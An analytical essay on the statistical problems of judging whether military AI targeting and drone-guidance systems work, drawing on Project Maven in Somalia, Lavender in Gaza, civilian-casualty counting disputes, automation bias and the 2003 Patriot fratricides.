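Even a complete list of launches would not show whether AI guidance helps, because drones that have it may fly different missions from drones that don't. As a hypothetical example, suppose easy missions succeed 80 percent of the time and hard ones 10 percent, with or without AI guidance. AI-guided drones fly 90 easy missions and 10 hard ones, while manually flown drones fly 10 easy and 90 hard. The AI-guided drones would be expected to succeed 73 times and the manually flown ones 17 times, even though the guidance made no difference.

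| | Hits on easy missions | Hits on hard missions | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drones | 72 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 73% |
| Manual drones | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17% |

The AI drones look more than four times as good, although the software adds nothing. The comparison is confounded because the difficulty of the mission changed along with the guidance, so someone comparing only the totals would attribute the whole difference to the guidance.

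The opposite assignment can hide a real benefit. Suppose the software raises the success rate from 80 to 90 percent on easy missions and from 10 to 20 percent on hard ones, and commanders use it mostly on the hard ones. The AI drones fly 10 easy missions and 90 hard ones, and score 9 + 18 = 27 hits. The manual drones fly 90 easy missions and 10 hard ones, and score 72 + 1 = 73. A buyer who saw only the totals would reject the software, even though it doubles the success rate on hard missions.

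It isn't clear which of these is closer to what happens at the front. Terminal guidance is meant to help where jamming cuts the radio link, so crews may well save it for the most heavily jammed sectors. But a maker selling a new product has good reason to want its early flights to go well, and the unit trying it out may be unusually good. The direction of the error could also change as the module goes from scarce to standard equipment.

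### Recommendations that people reject

Decision-support software has an additional filter, because a person approves or rejects each target it nominates. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets, of which 50 are genuine. Officers approve 40 nominations, of which 32 are genuine, and reject the other 60. If investigators could establish the truth about every strike, they would find that 80 percent hit a genuine target. But only 50 percent of the software's nominations were genuine, and the officers' judgment accounts for the difference. The other 18 genuine targets are among the rejected nominations, which probably nobody checked.

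Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. This makes it hard to compare an algorithm with judges, because the algorithm might recommend releasing people whom the judges jailed. Judges also see things that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the released and the jailed may differ even when their recorded data look alike.

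The researchers use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a stricter one 80 percent. The researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and use the algorithm to remove those it rates riskiest until the remaining group equals 80 percent of the lenient judge's defendants. They then compare failures in this group with those among the people the strict judge released. This works only if both judges see similar defendants, and it doesn't test the release of anyone the lenient judge jailed.

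An army could try the same with officers who approve different shares of nominations, but it would have to assign them nominations more or less at random, and the hardest cases may go to the most experienced officer. It would be simpler to send a reconnaissance drone to look at a sample of the rejected nominations. This would help measure the software's precision without any extra strikes, but it would reveal nothing about targets the software never nominated.

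How much officers filter the system's nominations also varies. One officer who used Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for AI in targeting, described approving its conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Katrina Manson quotes the officer in her book on the programme, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. An 80 percent success rate with careful officers does not show what the rate would be if they approved nearly everything. In the example above, it would fall to 50 percent if all 100 nominations were struck.

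### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The most prominent attempt to measure how AI affected the results of real strikes compares two periods in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records kept by Airwars, a British group that tracks reports of civilian harm. Airwars published the investigation jointly with the American news site The Intercept, under the title *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The dividing line is December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven's software, which detected objects in drone footage, arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were present.

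Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the article's figures for strikes and deaths in the two years on either side of the rollout. The death figures are Airwars's minimum counts, which are uncertain, and the strike figures include some strikes that the United States has not confirmed.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
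| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike.

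Chance could explain some of that rise. The shares in the last row correspond to reported harm in about 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap of about this size roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even more sensitive to chance, because a few strikes can account for many of the deaths. Removing one strike that killed ten people would lower the later figure from 0.52 to 0.45.

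The bigger difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that this led to airstrikes the command would not have carried out before. The Intercept's article, *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, gives 14 US airstrikes for 2016, 47 for 2018 and 63 for 2019. Shabibi also notes that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

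Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without AI. They also applied during roughly the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones either. Comparing those nine months with the two years that followed would be fairer, because the looser rules covered both. But that would leave fewer than 64 strikes in the nine-month period, and the changes in command and contracting might still affect the comparison.

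It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved Maven, because the number of US strikes involving it remains classified. According to Kraus's review, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only over time found that it sometimes helped. Outsiders can rarely link Maven even to a single strike. Airwars describes a US official's statement about strikes in Iraq in February 2024 as the first public declaration of such a link. "After December 2017" therefore means only that the strikes came after Maven arrived, and some of the 153 probably took place without it.

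Suppose Maven had a role in a third of the later strikes. If it doubled the deaths per strike in those cases and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise by a third, which is about what Airwars recorded. But the overall rate would be the same if Maven had halved the deaths per strike in those cases while the looser rules raised them by about 60 percent across all strikes. The published totals therefore don't show whether Maven made strikes more or less deadly for civilians.

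Critics of the technology therefore cannot use the comparison to establish that AI caused the increase, and Shabibi writes that other factors contributed. The comparison does support his narrower conclusion that there is no evidence of the reduction in harm that advocates promised. The rate rose, but it should have fallen if Maven had made strikes safer by enough to outweigh the other factors.

Advocates can reasonably reply that a smaller benefit might not show up in the figures, and that the software of 2017 is a poor guide to today's, since Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But their own evidence is no better. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, a Maven team member wrote that the victims would have lived if the programme had put AI on military drone feeds sooner. Nobody can check this, because the strike went ahead without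 the software. Palantir, which makes Maven's main platform, told Shabibi that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians", but the part of its reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

Critics and advocates may also disagree about what to count. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets, faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. If it did, dividing deaths by strikes leaves out part of its effect. A tool can make each strike safer and still increase total civilian deaths. At 0.30 deaths per strike, well below the rate before Maven, 153 strikes would still have killed about 46 people, compared with 25 in the earlier period. Judging whether the software identifies targets accurately requires the rate per strike, and judging what its arrival meant for Somalis requires the total as well.

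### Better comparisons

The most basic remedy is to log every launch, including those that fail. Ukraine has begun to do something like this. In January 2026 Fedorov ordered the rollout of Mission Control, part of the Delta system, where each crew enters its drone type, launch point, route and mission. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*, he said the points scheme showed completed missions and each crew's contribution, but that this was "not enough".

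The ministry announced in *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* that by early March all army corps were using Mission Control and had generated over 150,000 reports. It describes the system as recording all operations with uncrewed systems, but the number of reports seems low for that. Drones struck about 68,000 targets a month in 2025, so even if half of all attack flights succeeded, there would be over 130,000 attack flights a month, plus reconnaissance and supply flights. Units may have joined gradually, though, and one report may cover several flights.

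A log of this kind could supply the missing denominator if crews also entered flights that achieved nothing. They have little reason to do so at the end of a long day, especially if commanders use the same data to rank them. Evaluating guidance software would also require the log to record whether the drone had the software, whether the pilot tried to use it, and how the flight ended. The ground station could record much of this automatically, but it would have to do so during the flight because the drone usually doesn't come back.

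With such a log, analysts could compare AI and manual flights that were similar in distance, weather, type of target and the unit that flew them. In the invented example above, this would show that both kinds of drone hit 80 percent of the time on easy missions and 10 percent on hard ones. But the AI drones flew only ten hard missions, and one hit in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. The analysts would still know very little about how the AI drones perform on the missions that matter most. Matching on more conditions would make the groups even smaller. Analysts also can't match on conditions that nobody recorded. If pilots save the AI drones for days when the jamming seems bad, and nobody records that impression, the matched flights will still differ.

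Random assignment deals with differences that nobody recorded. A unit could fit all its drones with the same guidance module and have the software randomly decide at launch whether the pilot can use it. Crews should not know the result when they choose the mission, or they might pick easier missions for drones with working guidance. Analysts then have to count every launch in its assigned group, including drones that crashed on the way. If they counted only drones that locked on, the selection effect would return.

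Such a trial can be fairly small if the software helps a lot. If manual drones hit 30 percent of the time and the software raises this to 45 percent, about 160 launches in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent with the same probability would take nearly 1,400 launches in each group. Assigning launches by lot within the same unit on the same day also helps, because both groups then face the same jammers and a bad day affects them about equally.

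A trial switches off a function that soldiers' lives may depend on, so a commander who already has good evidence that it works should not withhold it to get a cleaner comparison. The case for a trial is much stronger when people don't know whether the function helps, or when there are too few modules to go round. If a brigade has 200 modules for 400 drones, half of the drones will go without anyway, and a lottery gives no unit less than it could otherwise have expected. The crews may still object if they think they could allocate the modules better themselves. They could be right, but if they did the allocating, nobody would find out how much the modules contributed.

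The laws of war also limit such trials. They require attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, so it could be unlawful to switch off a function that helps with this, or to use recognition software that people have reason to think unreliable. For decision support, an army could instead run the software and record its nominations while officers choose targets without seeing them. The record would show which targets the software would have proposed, including ones the officers missed, but not how the same officers would have behaved if they had seen the list and had only a few seconds to approve each entry.

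## How can anyone tell whether the system was right?

A complete log of launches, or even a randomised trial, is only useful if somebody can establish how each engagement turned out. Suppose recognition software labels a parked lorry as a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike, and a missile destroys the lorry. Drone film can show whether the missile hit its aim point, but it may not show whether the lorry carried rockets, and the explosion may leave little to examine. The software may also have missed a real launcher under nearby trees or a family behind the lorry. These errors are even harder to discover because nobody had a reason to look there.

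Each of these facts needs its own evidence. To confirm the hit, an analyst needs a picture of the right place taken soon after the strike. To confirm that the target was what the system said it was, the analyst needs information about the lorry from a source other than the video that led to the label. To learn what the system missed, someone has to check places and people the software did not flag.

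### Battle damage assessment

Armies make their own estimates of what a strike hit and what it did, using a procedure called battle damage assessment. Analysts usually begin with physical damage, comparing images from before and after the strike. They then estimate functional damage, meaning whether the target can still do its job. A radar with an intact dish may have stopped transmitting because the strike cut its power, so analysts may need intercepted signals as well as images. Finally, they consider the effect on the larger system that the target belonged to. If neighbouring radars cover the same sky, destroying one may hardly weaken the enemy's air defence.

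Battle damage assessment is mainly used to decide whether to strike again. According to the encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment*, analysts following guidance from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ask whether the weapon had the desired effect, how far the effect extended, whether there was collateral damage, and whether the strike met the commander's objectives. These questions don't cover whether the planners identified the target correctly, so an analyst could truthfully report the complete destruction of a "command post" that was really a family home.

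Damage assessment sometimes produces evidence about a target's identity. If a building burns for hours with repeated explosions, it probably held ammunition. Assessing collateral damage can also raise doubts about the identification, but an aerial camera rarely shows who was inside a collapsed building.

Battlefield deployment produces almost no evidence about what a system missed, because analysts start from the list of targets the army struck. They may discover a hidden launcher if it fires the next day, but one that doesn't fire never enters the record.

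### Scoring a system against its own sources

Even when people check a target's identity, they may be using the same records the system used to identify the target. This circular checking can hide most of a system's errors.

For example, software might mark 1,000 people as fighters, partly from phone records, and be wrong about 100 of them. In 80 of those cases, the phone has a new owner but the database still lists the old one. A checker who uses the same database will count those 80 marks as correct, along with the 900 that are, and report 98 percent accuracy when the true figure is 90 percent. Checking a larger sample this way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

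The same thing can happen with images. If analysts mistake a certain farm trailer for a howitzer when they label the training video, the model will learn the mistake. If the same analysts then label the test video, they will score the model's mistake as a correct answer.

A useful check needs a source that could have contradicted the system, such as a visit to the site, an interview, a different sensor or a captured document. The checkers should not know what the software concluded, because a box marked "tank" around a blurred shape may persuade them that they see a tank. If they also review people or objects that the software did not flag, they can measure misses as well as false alarms.

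### When outcomes are missing

Often nobody knows how an engagement ended. If 400 of 1,000 engagements have usable video, and 320 of those 400 succeeded, the observed success rate is 80 percent. But the other 600 could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 32 percent (320 in 1,000) to 92 percent (920 in 1,000).

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach into a general method, and statisticians call such limits Manski's bounds. The gap between them equals the share of missing outcomes, here 60 percentage points. A million engagements with the same share of missing video would leave the same gap. If the old equipment is known to succeed half the time, a buyer can't tell from these bounds whether the new system is better or worse.

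An analyst can narrow the bounds by making an assumption. Failed flights are less likely to leave film, so the analyst might assume that the unfilmed engagements succeeded no more often than the filmed ones. This lowers the upper limit from 92 percent to 80, but the new limit is only as reliable as the assumption.

It is better to investigate some of the missing cases. If investigators pick 100 of the 600 at random and establish that 45 succeeded, they can estimate that about 270 of the 600 did. Adding the 320 known successes gives 590 in 1,000, or 59 percent. The 45 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, but it applies to only 60 percent of the engagements, so the margin on the overall rate is about 6 points. The buyer can be fairly confident that the new system's success rate is above 50 percent.

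| What the analysts know or assume | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only the filmed engagements | 80% |
| Nothing about the other 600 | 32–92% |
| The other 600 went no better than the filmed ones | 32–80% |
| A random audit of 100 finds 45 successes | 59%, give or take 6 points |
| The audit finds 36 successes and cannot resolve 20 cases | 54–66%, before sampling error |

The last row is closer to what would happen in a war. Investigators might send a reconnaissance drone to one site, buy a satellite image of another, and never learn what happened at a third. Even so, the range is 12 points wide instead of 60. Investigators have to choose the sites at random, because the sites that are easiest to reach may also be the ones where strikes went best.

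Begg and Greenes analysed a related distortion, verification bias, in medical tests in 1983. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks suspicious, so they seldom discover disease in patients whose scans looked clear, and the scan seems to miss very little. An army that mostly checks the objects its software flagged will make the same mistake. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, the software has examined 1,000 vehicles.

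| | Flagged as targets | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 200 | 800 |
| Vehicles that analysts checked | 160 | 40 |
| Real targets among those checked | 120 | 4 |
| Estimated real targets in the whole group | 150 | 80 |

Among the checked vehicles, the software flagged 120 of the 124 real targets, an apparent recall of 97 percent. Begg and Greenes's correction scales the results for each group up to the group's full size. Three-quarters of the checked vehicles in the flagged group were real targets, which implies 150 real targets in that whole group. A tenth of the checked vehicles in the unflagged group were real targets, which implies another 80. The software therefore flagged 150 of about 230 real targets, a recall of 65 percent. Its precision is 75 percent with or without the correction.

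The method assumes that, within each group, analysts chose which vehicles to check without regard to what they really were. The estimate of 80 missed targets also rests on only four discoveries, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent. An army that could check another hundred vehicles would learn most about recall by choosing ones the software had not flagged.

### Lavender's 90 percent

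A check of this kind reportedly preceded one of the largest known uses of AI in targeting. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes software of that name that Israel's army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for the same traits in everyone else. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

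The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90 percent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved its sweeping use.

Random sampling was a strength of this check, and the sample was large enough that chance mattered little. If it contained 300 people, the 95 percent interval would run from about 86 to 93 percent. It is much less clear what the staff measured. They belonged to the organisation that wanted the targets, and +972 Magazine does not report which records they consulted or whether they knew Lavender's ratings. If they used the same phone data and lists as the software, the check was partly circular. An officer the magazine calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when targets had given their phone to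 a son, a brother or another man. Looking up the phone again would not have exposed such an error.

The standard for a correct answer was also loose. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so a police officer or a civil defence worker could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". Checkers who used the same definition would have counted such a person as correctly identified. The Israeli military describes a lawful target more narrowly, as a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly participates in hostilities. If one in nine of the people counted as correct was a civilian employee, Lavender's accuracy by that legal standard would have been 80 percent.

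At the reported scale, an error rate of 10 percent means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, the plausible range would be roughly 2,600 to 5,100. These figures include people the army may not have struck and exclude everyone who died alongside a target. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, so the strikes could have killed many civilians even if every name had been correct.

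The 90 percent may not apply to all 37,000 names either. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. People just above a lowered threshold resemble known militants less closely, so more of the added names are likely to be wrong. If the first 20,000 names were 90 percent correct and the next 17,000 only 70 percent, the whole list would be 81 percent correct and contain about 7,100 errors. The army would have needed a new sample to measure accuracy each time it moved the threshold.

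Because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, the 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of marked people who were militants. It doesn't measure how many militants the software missed. If 33,300 of the 37,000 marks were correct and the armed groups had 40,000 members, Lavender found 83 percent of them. If they had 60,000, it found 56 percent. Calling the figure "accuracy" obscures this distinction. In a population of 2.3 million with 40,000 militants, software that marked nobody would be right about 98 percent of people but would find no militants.

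The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and says analysts must independently verify each target. The officers said the only check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds.

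If analysts examined each name independently, the share of wrong people would have been lower among those the army struck than on the list, by an amount that depends on the analysts' sources. The military's statement contains no error rate for either stage. Its denial that it uses AI to make such predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained on video. In it, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and setting a threshold. He added that people make the final decisions, so the lecture doesn't settle how carefully officers checked the names later that year.

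Outsiders can't resolve the dispute by examining the software. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that nobody outside knows which characteristics the system used. If it looked for men of fighting age with some connection to Hamas, its output would reveal little about whether a particular man was a lawful target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

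The strikes could have provided better evidence than the early sample, but the officers said the army stopped collecting it. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had also died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. +972 Magazine reports that, to save time, the army dropped this procedure for junior suspects whom AI had marked. One source said the air force reported whether the building had blown up, "and that's it". The army could therefore have bombed thousands of homes without learning anything more about whether Lavender had picked the right people. B. said the system "has proven itself", but if the other officers are right, the early sample was the only measurement he could have relied on.

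The officers described a similar gap in the software that predicted civilian deaths. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five. Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong about every house, for instance if half the houses are empty and the other half are full. One source said the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. The military told The Guardian that commanders judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, and "naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". That is a reasonable way to judge a commander's decision, but nobody can find out whether the estimates commanders rely on are accurate without checking them against the results.

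### Official and outside counts

Even when armies and outside investigators study the same strikes, they can reach very different conclusions. In March 2019, US Africa Command said it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017. Amnesty International had just published evidence that five of those strikes killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

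The two sides used different evidence. Amnesty's researchers interviewed witnesses, survivors and medical staff, and studied photographs and satellite images. Africa Command reviewed surveillance footage, intercepted signals and public reports. It did not send anyone to the sites, partly because of the danger and partly because it was already confident about what had happened. It also argued that the armed group al-Shabaab circulated doctored footage and forced people to make false claims. That is a good reason to test witness accounts carefully, but it doesn't show that the command's own footage was enough to establish whether a dead man was a farmer.

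Amnesty's count of 14 deaths in five strikes can't be scaled up to all 100 strikes, because its researchers presumably looked where they had reason to suspect civilian deaths. But even one confirmed death was enough to disprove a claim that no civilians died.

That confirmation came within weeks, for a strike that was not among Amnesty's five. On 1 April 2018, US forces struck a vehicle near the town of El Burr. The Intercept reports that Africa Command announced a day later that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but admitted in 2019 that a woman and a child were among the dead. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) adds a teenage boy. Civil society groups had supplied new information, and reviewers re-examined the strike footage with new methods and interviewed more people. If all three civilians were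 among the original five, an analyst scoring the strike would have recorded five correct identifications out of five in 2018, three in 2019, and at most two by 2026.

The definition of a combatant can also hide errors. Brigadier General Bolduc, the former special operations commander, told The Intercept that men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in areas that supported the group. Africa Command disputed this. However, it publicly reported killing four terrorists in a strike on 2 August 2018, and according to an internal file that The Intercept obtained, reviewers had assessed only two of the men as armed and linked only three to al-Shabaab through unspecified "circumstantial factors". Amnesty, which interviewed seven people about the strike, concluded that three of the dead were a businessman and two well-diggers. If reviewers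 count a man as a fighter because he was near one, they cannot find that a system mistook a bystander for a fighter.

Official and outside counts were much closer to each other for two strikes in Yemen in 2025, during a seven-week US campaign against the Houthi movement. The Department of War accepts that one strike, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 civilians and that another, near Saada, killed 68. (The report's text gives 47 killed and 68 injured near Saada, but its table reverses those numbers, and its totals match the table.) The department also counts five deaths from a third strike, in Sanaa, which brings the official total for the campaign to 153.

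Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, slightly above the official figure. For Sanaa, Airwars at first counted three or four deaths, slightly below the official figure for that strike. In total, though, Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, while the military has accepted three incidents and was still assessing 15 others in February 2026. Most of the difference between the totals therefore seems to come from which incidents the military has accepted so far.

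Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military, which then confirmed them from imagery, intelligence and public reports. The area was contested, so the military did not visit the sites or interview witnesses. Its standard for confirming an incident is that civilian casualties were "more likely than not". An army can therefore sometimes establish civilian deaths from a distance, but it may need outsiders to tell it where to look. An incident in a village with no phone signal and no local journalist might be missing from both the military's count and Airwars's.

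Ras Isa also shows why confirming the target isn't enough. The site was certainly a port, and the weapons may well have hit their aim points. But most of the dead were port staff, according to Airwars, and the dispute is about the people who worked there. Whatever tools the planners used in Yemen, anyone evaluating an AI targeting system would depend on investigations like these for the ground truth. The comparison of Somali strikes before and after Maven depended on such investigations too.

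### A detection at Barisha

The AI's role is on record in one disputed strike from 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, which the people watching the video had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

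If the software's task was to find vehicles, it was right, and it did better than the people working alongside it. But the commander needed to know whether the people in the vehicles were a threat, and that remains in dispute. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Someone compiling Maven's record could therefore count Barisha as a correct detection, a fatal misidentification or an unknown outcome. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the men were legitimate targets, so that question should be recorded as unknown. The strike should still be included in the denominator of any success rate, because leaving out disputed strikes creates the same problem as leaving out engagements without video.

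### Fewer people to establish the facts

The United States had begun to build a better system for investigating such cases. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike and a New York Times investigation of other airstrikes, the Pentagon adopted a 133-action plan in 2022 to reduce and respond to civilian harm, according to ProPublica. The plan included trained staff at each command and a shared database of standard incident reports, which the Pentagon was due to start using on 1 October 2025.

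The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing parts of the programme. Although the secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision by April 2026, the Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and one command gave up most of its civilian-harm staff. The inspector general warned that the department may no longer comply with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. Even before the cuts, hiring was slow, and the committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action.

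The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supports the commands with expertise and analysis. Its staff shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it still had nine in July 2026. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

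The Intercept (2026) reported that in May 2026 the top US commander in the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties while saying that the military had no means to corroborate reports of certain strikes. Without those means, the military could not refute the reports either. In a success rate calculation, the outcomes of those strikes are missing, and counting them as free of civilian casualties would put the rate at the top of Manski's bounds.

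Some military leaders want to keep the civilian-protection programme for operational reasons. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and that the cuts raise the risk of failed strikes. Senior officers had advised Hegseth against ending the programme, and the department may restore part of it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

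Private ownership of the software also makes it harder to tell whether the system was right. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has enough access to data from companies' proprietary systems to monitor how the systems perform. Investigators might establish that a strike hit the wrong building but still lack the record of what the software recommended.

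No staff could investigate every strike in a large war. A study that the Center commissioned concluded that such wars may require broad estimates of harm instead of an inquiry into each incident. Auditing a random sample of strikes could provide those estimates with far fewer investigations, but it would still require trained people and a reliable list of strikes to sample from.

The Center has also developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians in a combat area. In one exercise, a pilot version cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent. The Center's annual report gives no figure for how often the validated information was correct.

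## When a strike goes wrong, can the AI's part in it be established?

Once investigators know what a strike hit, they still have to work out why. A target often begins as an entry in an intelligence database. Satellites and drones supply newer pictures, a model ranks possible targets, and an interface displays them. Then an operator reads the display, a commander approves the strike, and a weapon flies to the coordinates. The outcome depends on all seven steps. If each worked 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work 87 percent of the time, and a perfect model would raise that only to 89 percent.

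In practice the links aren't independent, because people catch some of the software's mistakes. Suppose software nominates 100 sites, ten of them wrong, and officers catch eight of the ten. The army then strikes two wrong sites. Perfect software would have prevented both strikes, and so would perfect officers, so dividing the blame between them by percentage makes little sense. Investigators can only ask what would have happened if one link had worked and the others had stayed the same.

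Successful strikes are just as hard to credit to the AI. If analysts correctly identified a barracks ten years ago and software put it on today's target list, a hit shows that the analysts did good work and the missile was accurate, but the software may only have saved someone a few hours of work.

Even when AI is known to have been used in a strike, its part in a mistake can remain unclear. After the February 2024 strikes in Iraq that a US official linked to Maven, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Given only these two official statements, either of two explanations could be true: the software flagged the wrong place, or it flagged a real target that he happened to be near.

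### Four kinds of error

Suppose an army bombs a clinic that occupies a former barracks. At least four kinds of error could lead to this.

In a model error, the software has correct and current information but produces a wrong output. It might process a recent photograph of the clinic, with ambulances outside, and label the building a barracks. To identify such an error, investigators need the original output, the exact inputs and the same version of the software, so that they can run it again.

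In a data error, the output follows from false information. The software lists the building as a barracks because the database does. To show this, investigators would need the database entry as it stood on the day of the strike, the date and source of every change to it, and independent evidence of what the building was.

In an error of reliance, a person accepts an output despite having the means and a reason to doubt it. Investigators would want to know what the screen showed, how long the officer looked at it, what else the officer opened, and how often the officer rejected other recommendations. Interviews help, but people forget and have reasons to protect themselves.

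In a procedural error, the organisation skips a check or never sets one up. For example, there may have been no rule requiring anyone to look at a new photograph before the strike. The relevant records are the rules in force, the signatures, any overridden warnings and the staff rosters.

One strike can involve all four. Whether an error counts as a model error or a data error also depends on what the software was for. If its job was to recommend military targets, it failed with the clinic, whatever the database contained, but if its job was to sort database entries, it worked correctly.

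### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, is a well-studied cause of errors of reliance. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain events. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. It was usually right, but the researchers made it miss some events and give wrong instructions for others.

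When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were fully reliable.

Targeting officers have more training and far more at stake than students in a simulator, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment is a good reason not to count a person's approval as an independent check. It also shows why automation bias is hard to prove in a single case. An officer who checks a recommendation carefully and one who barely reads it may leave the same approval in the record. The researchers could measure the bias because they had planted the errors and had a comparison group. An army could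 do the same in exercises by adding known mistakes to the target list.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Investigators have separated such causes before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between those incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt. Patriot used fixed rules instead of a trained model, but it also classified targets, and its crew had little time to question the result.

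In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study of Patriot's performance. It identified three main shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed poorly, as it already had in training exercises. Patriot units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The army also operated Patriot largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very unlikely mistake could be expected to happen sometimes.

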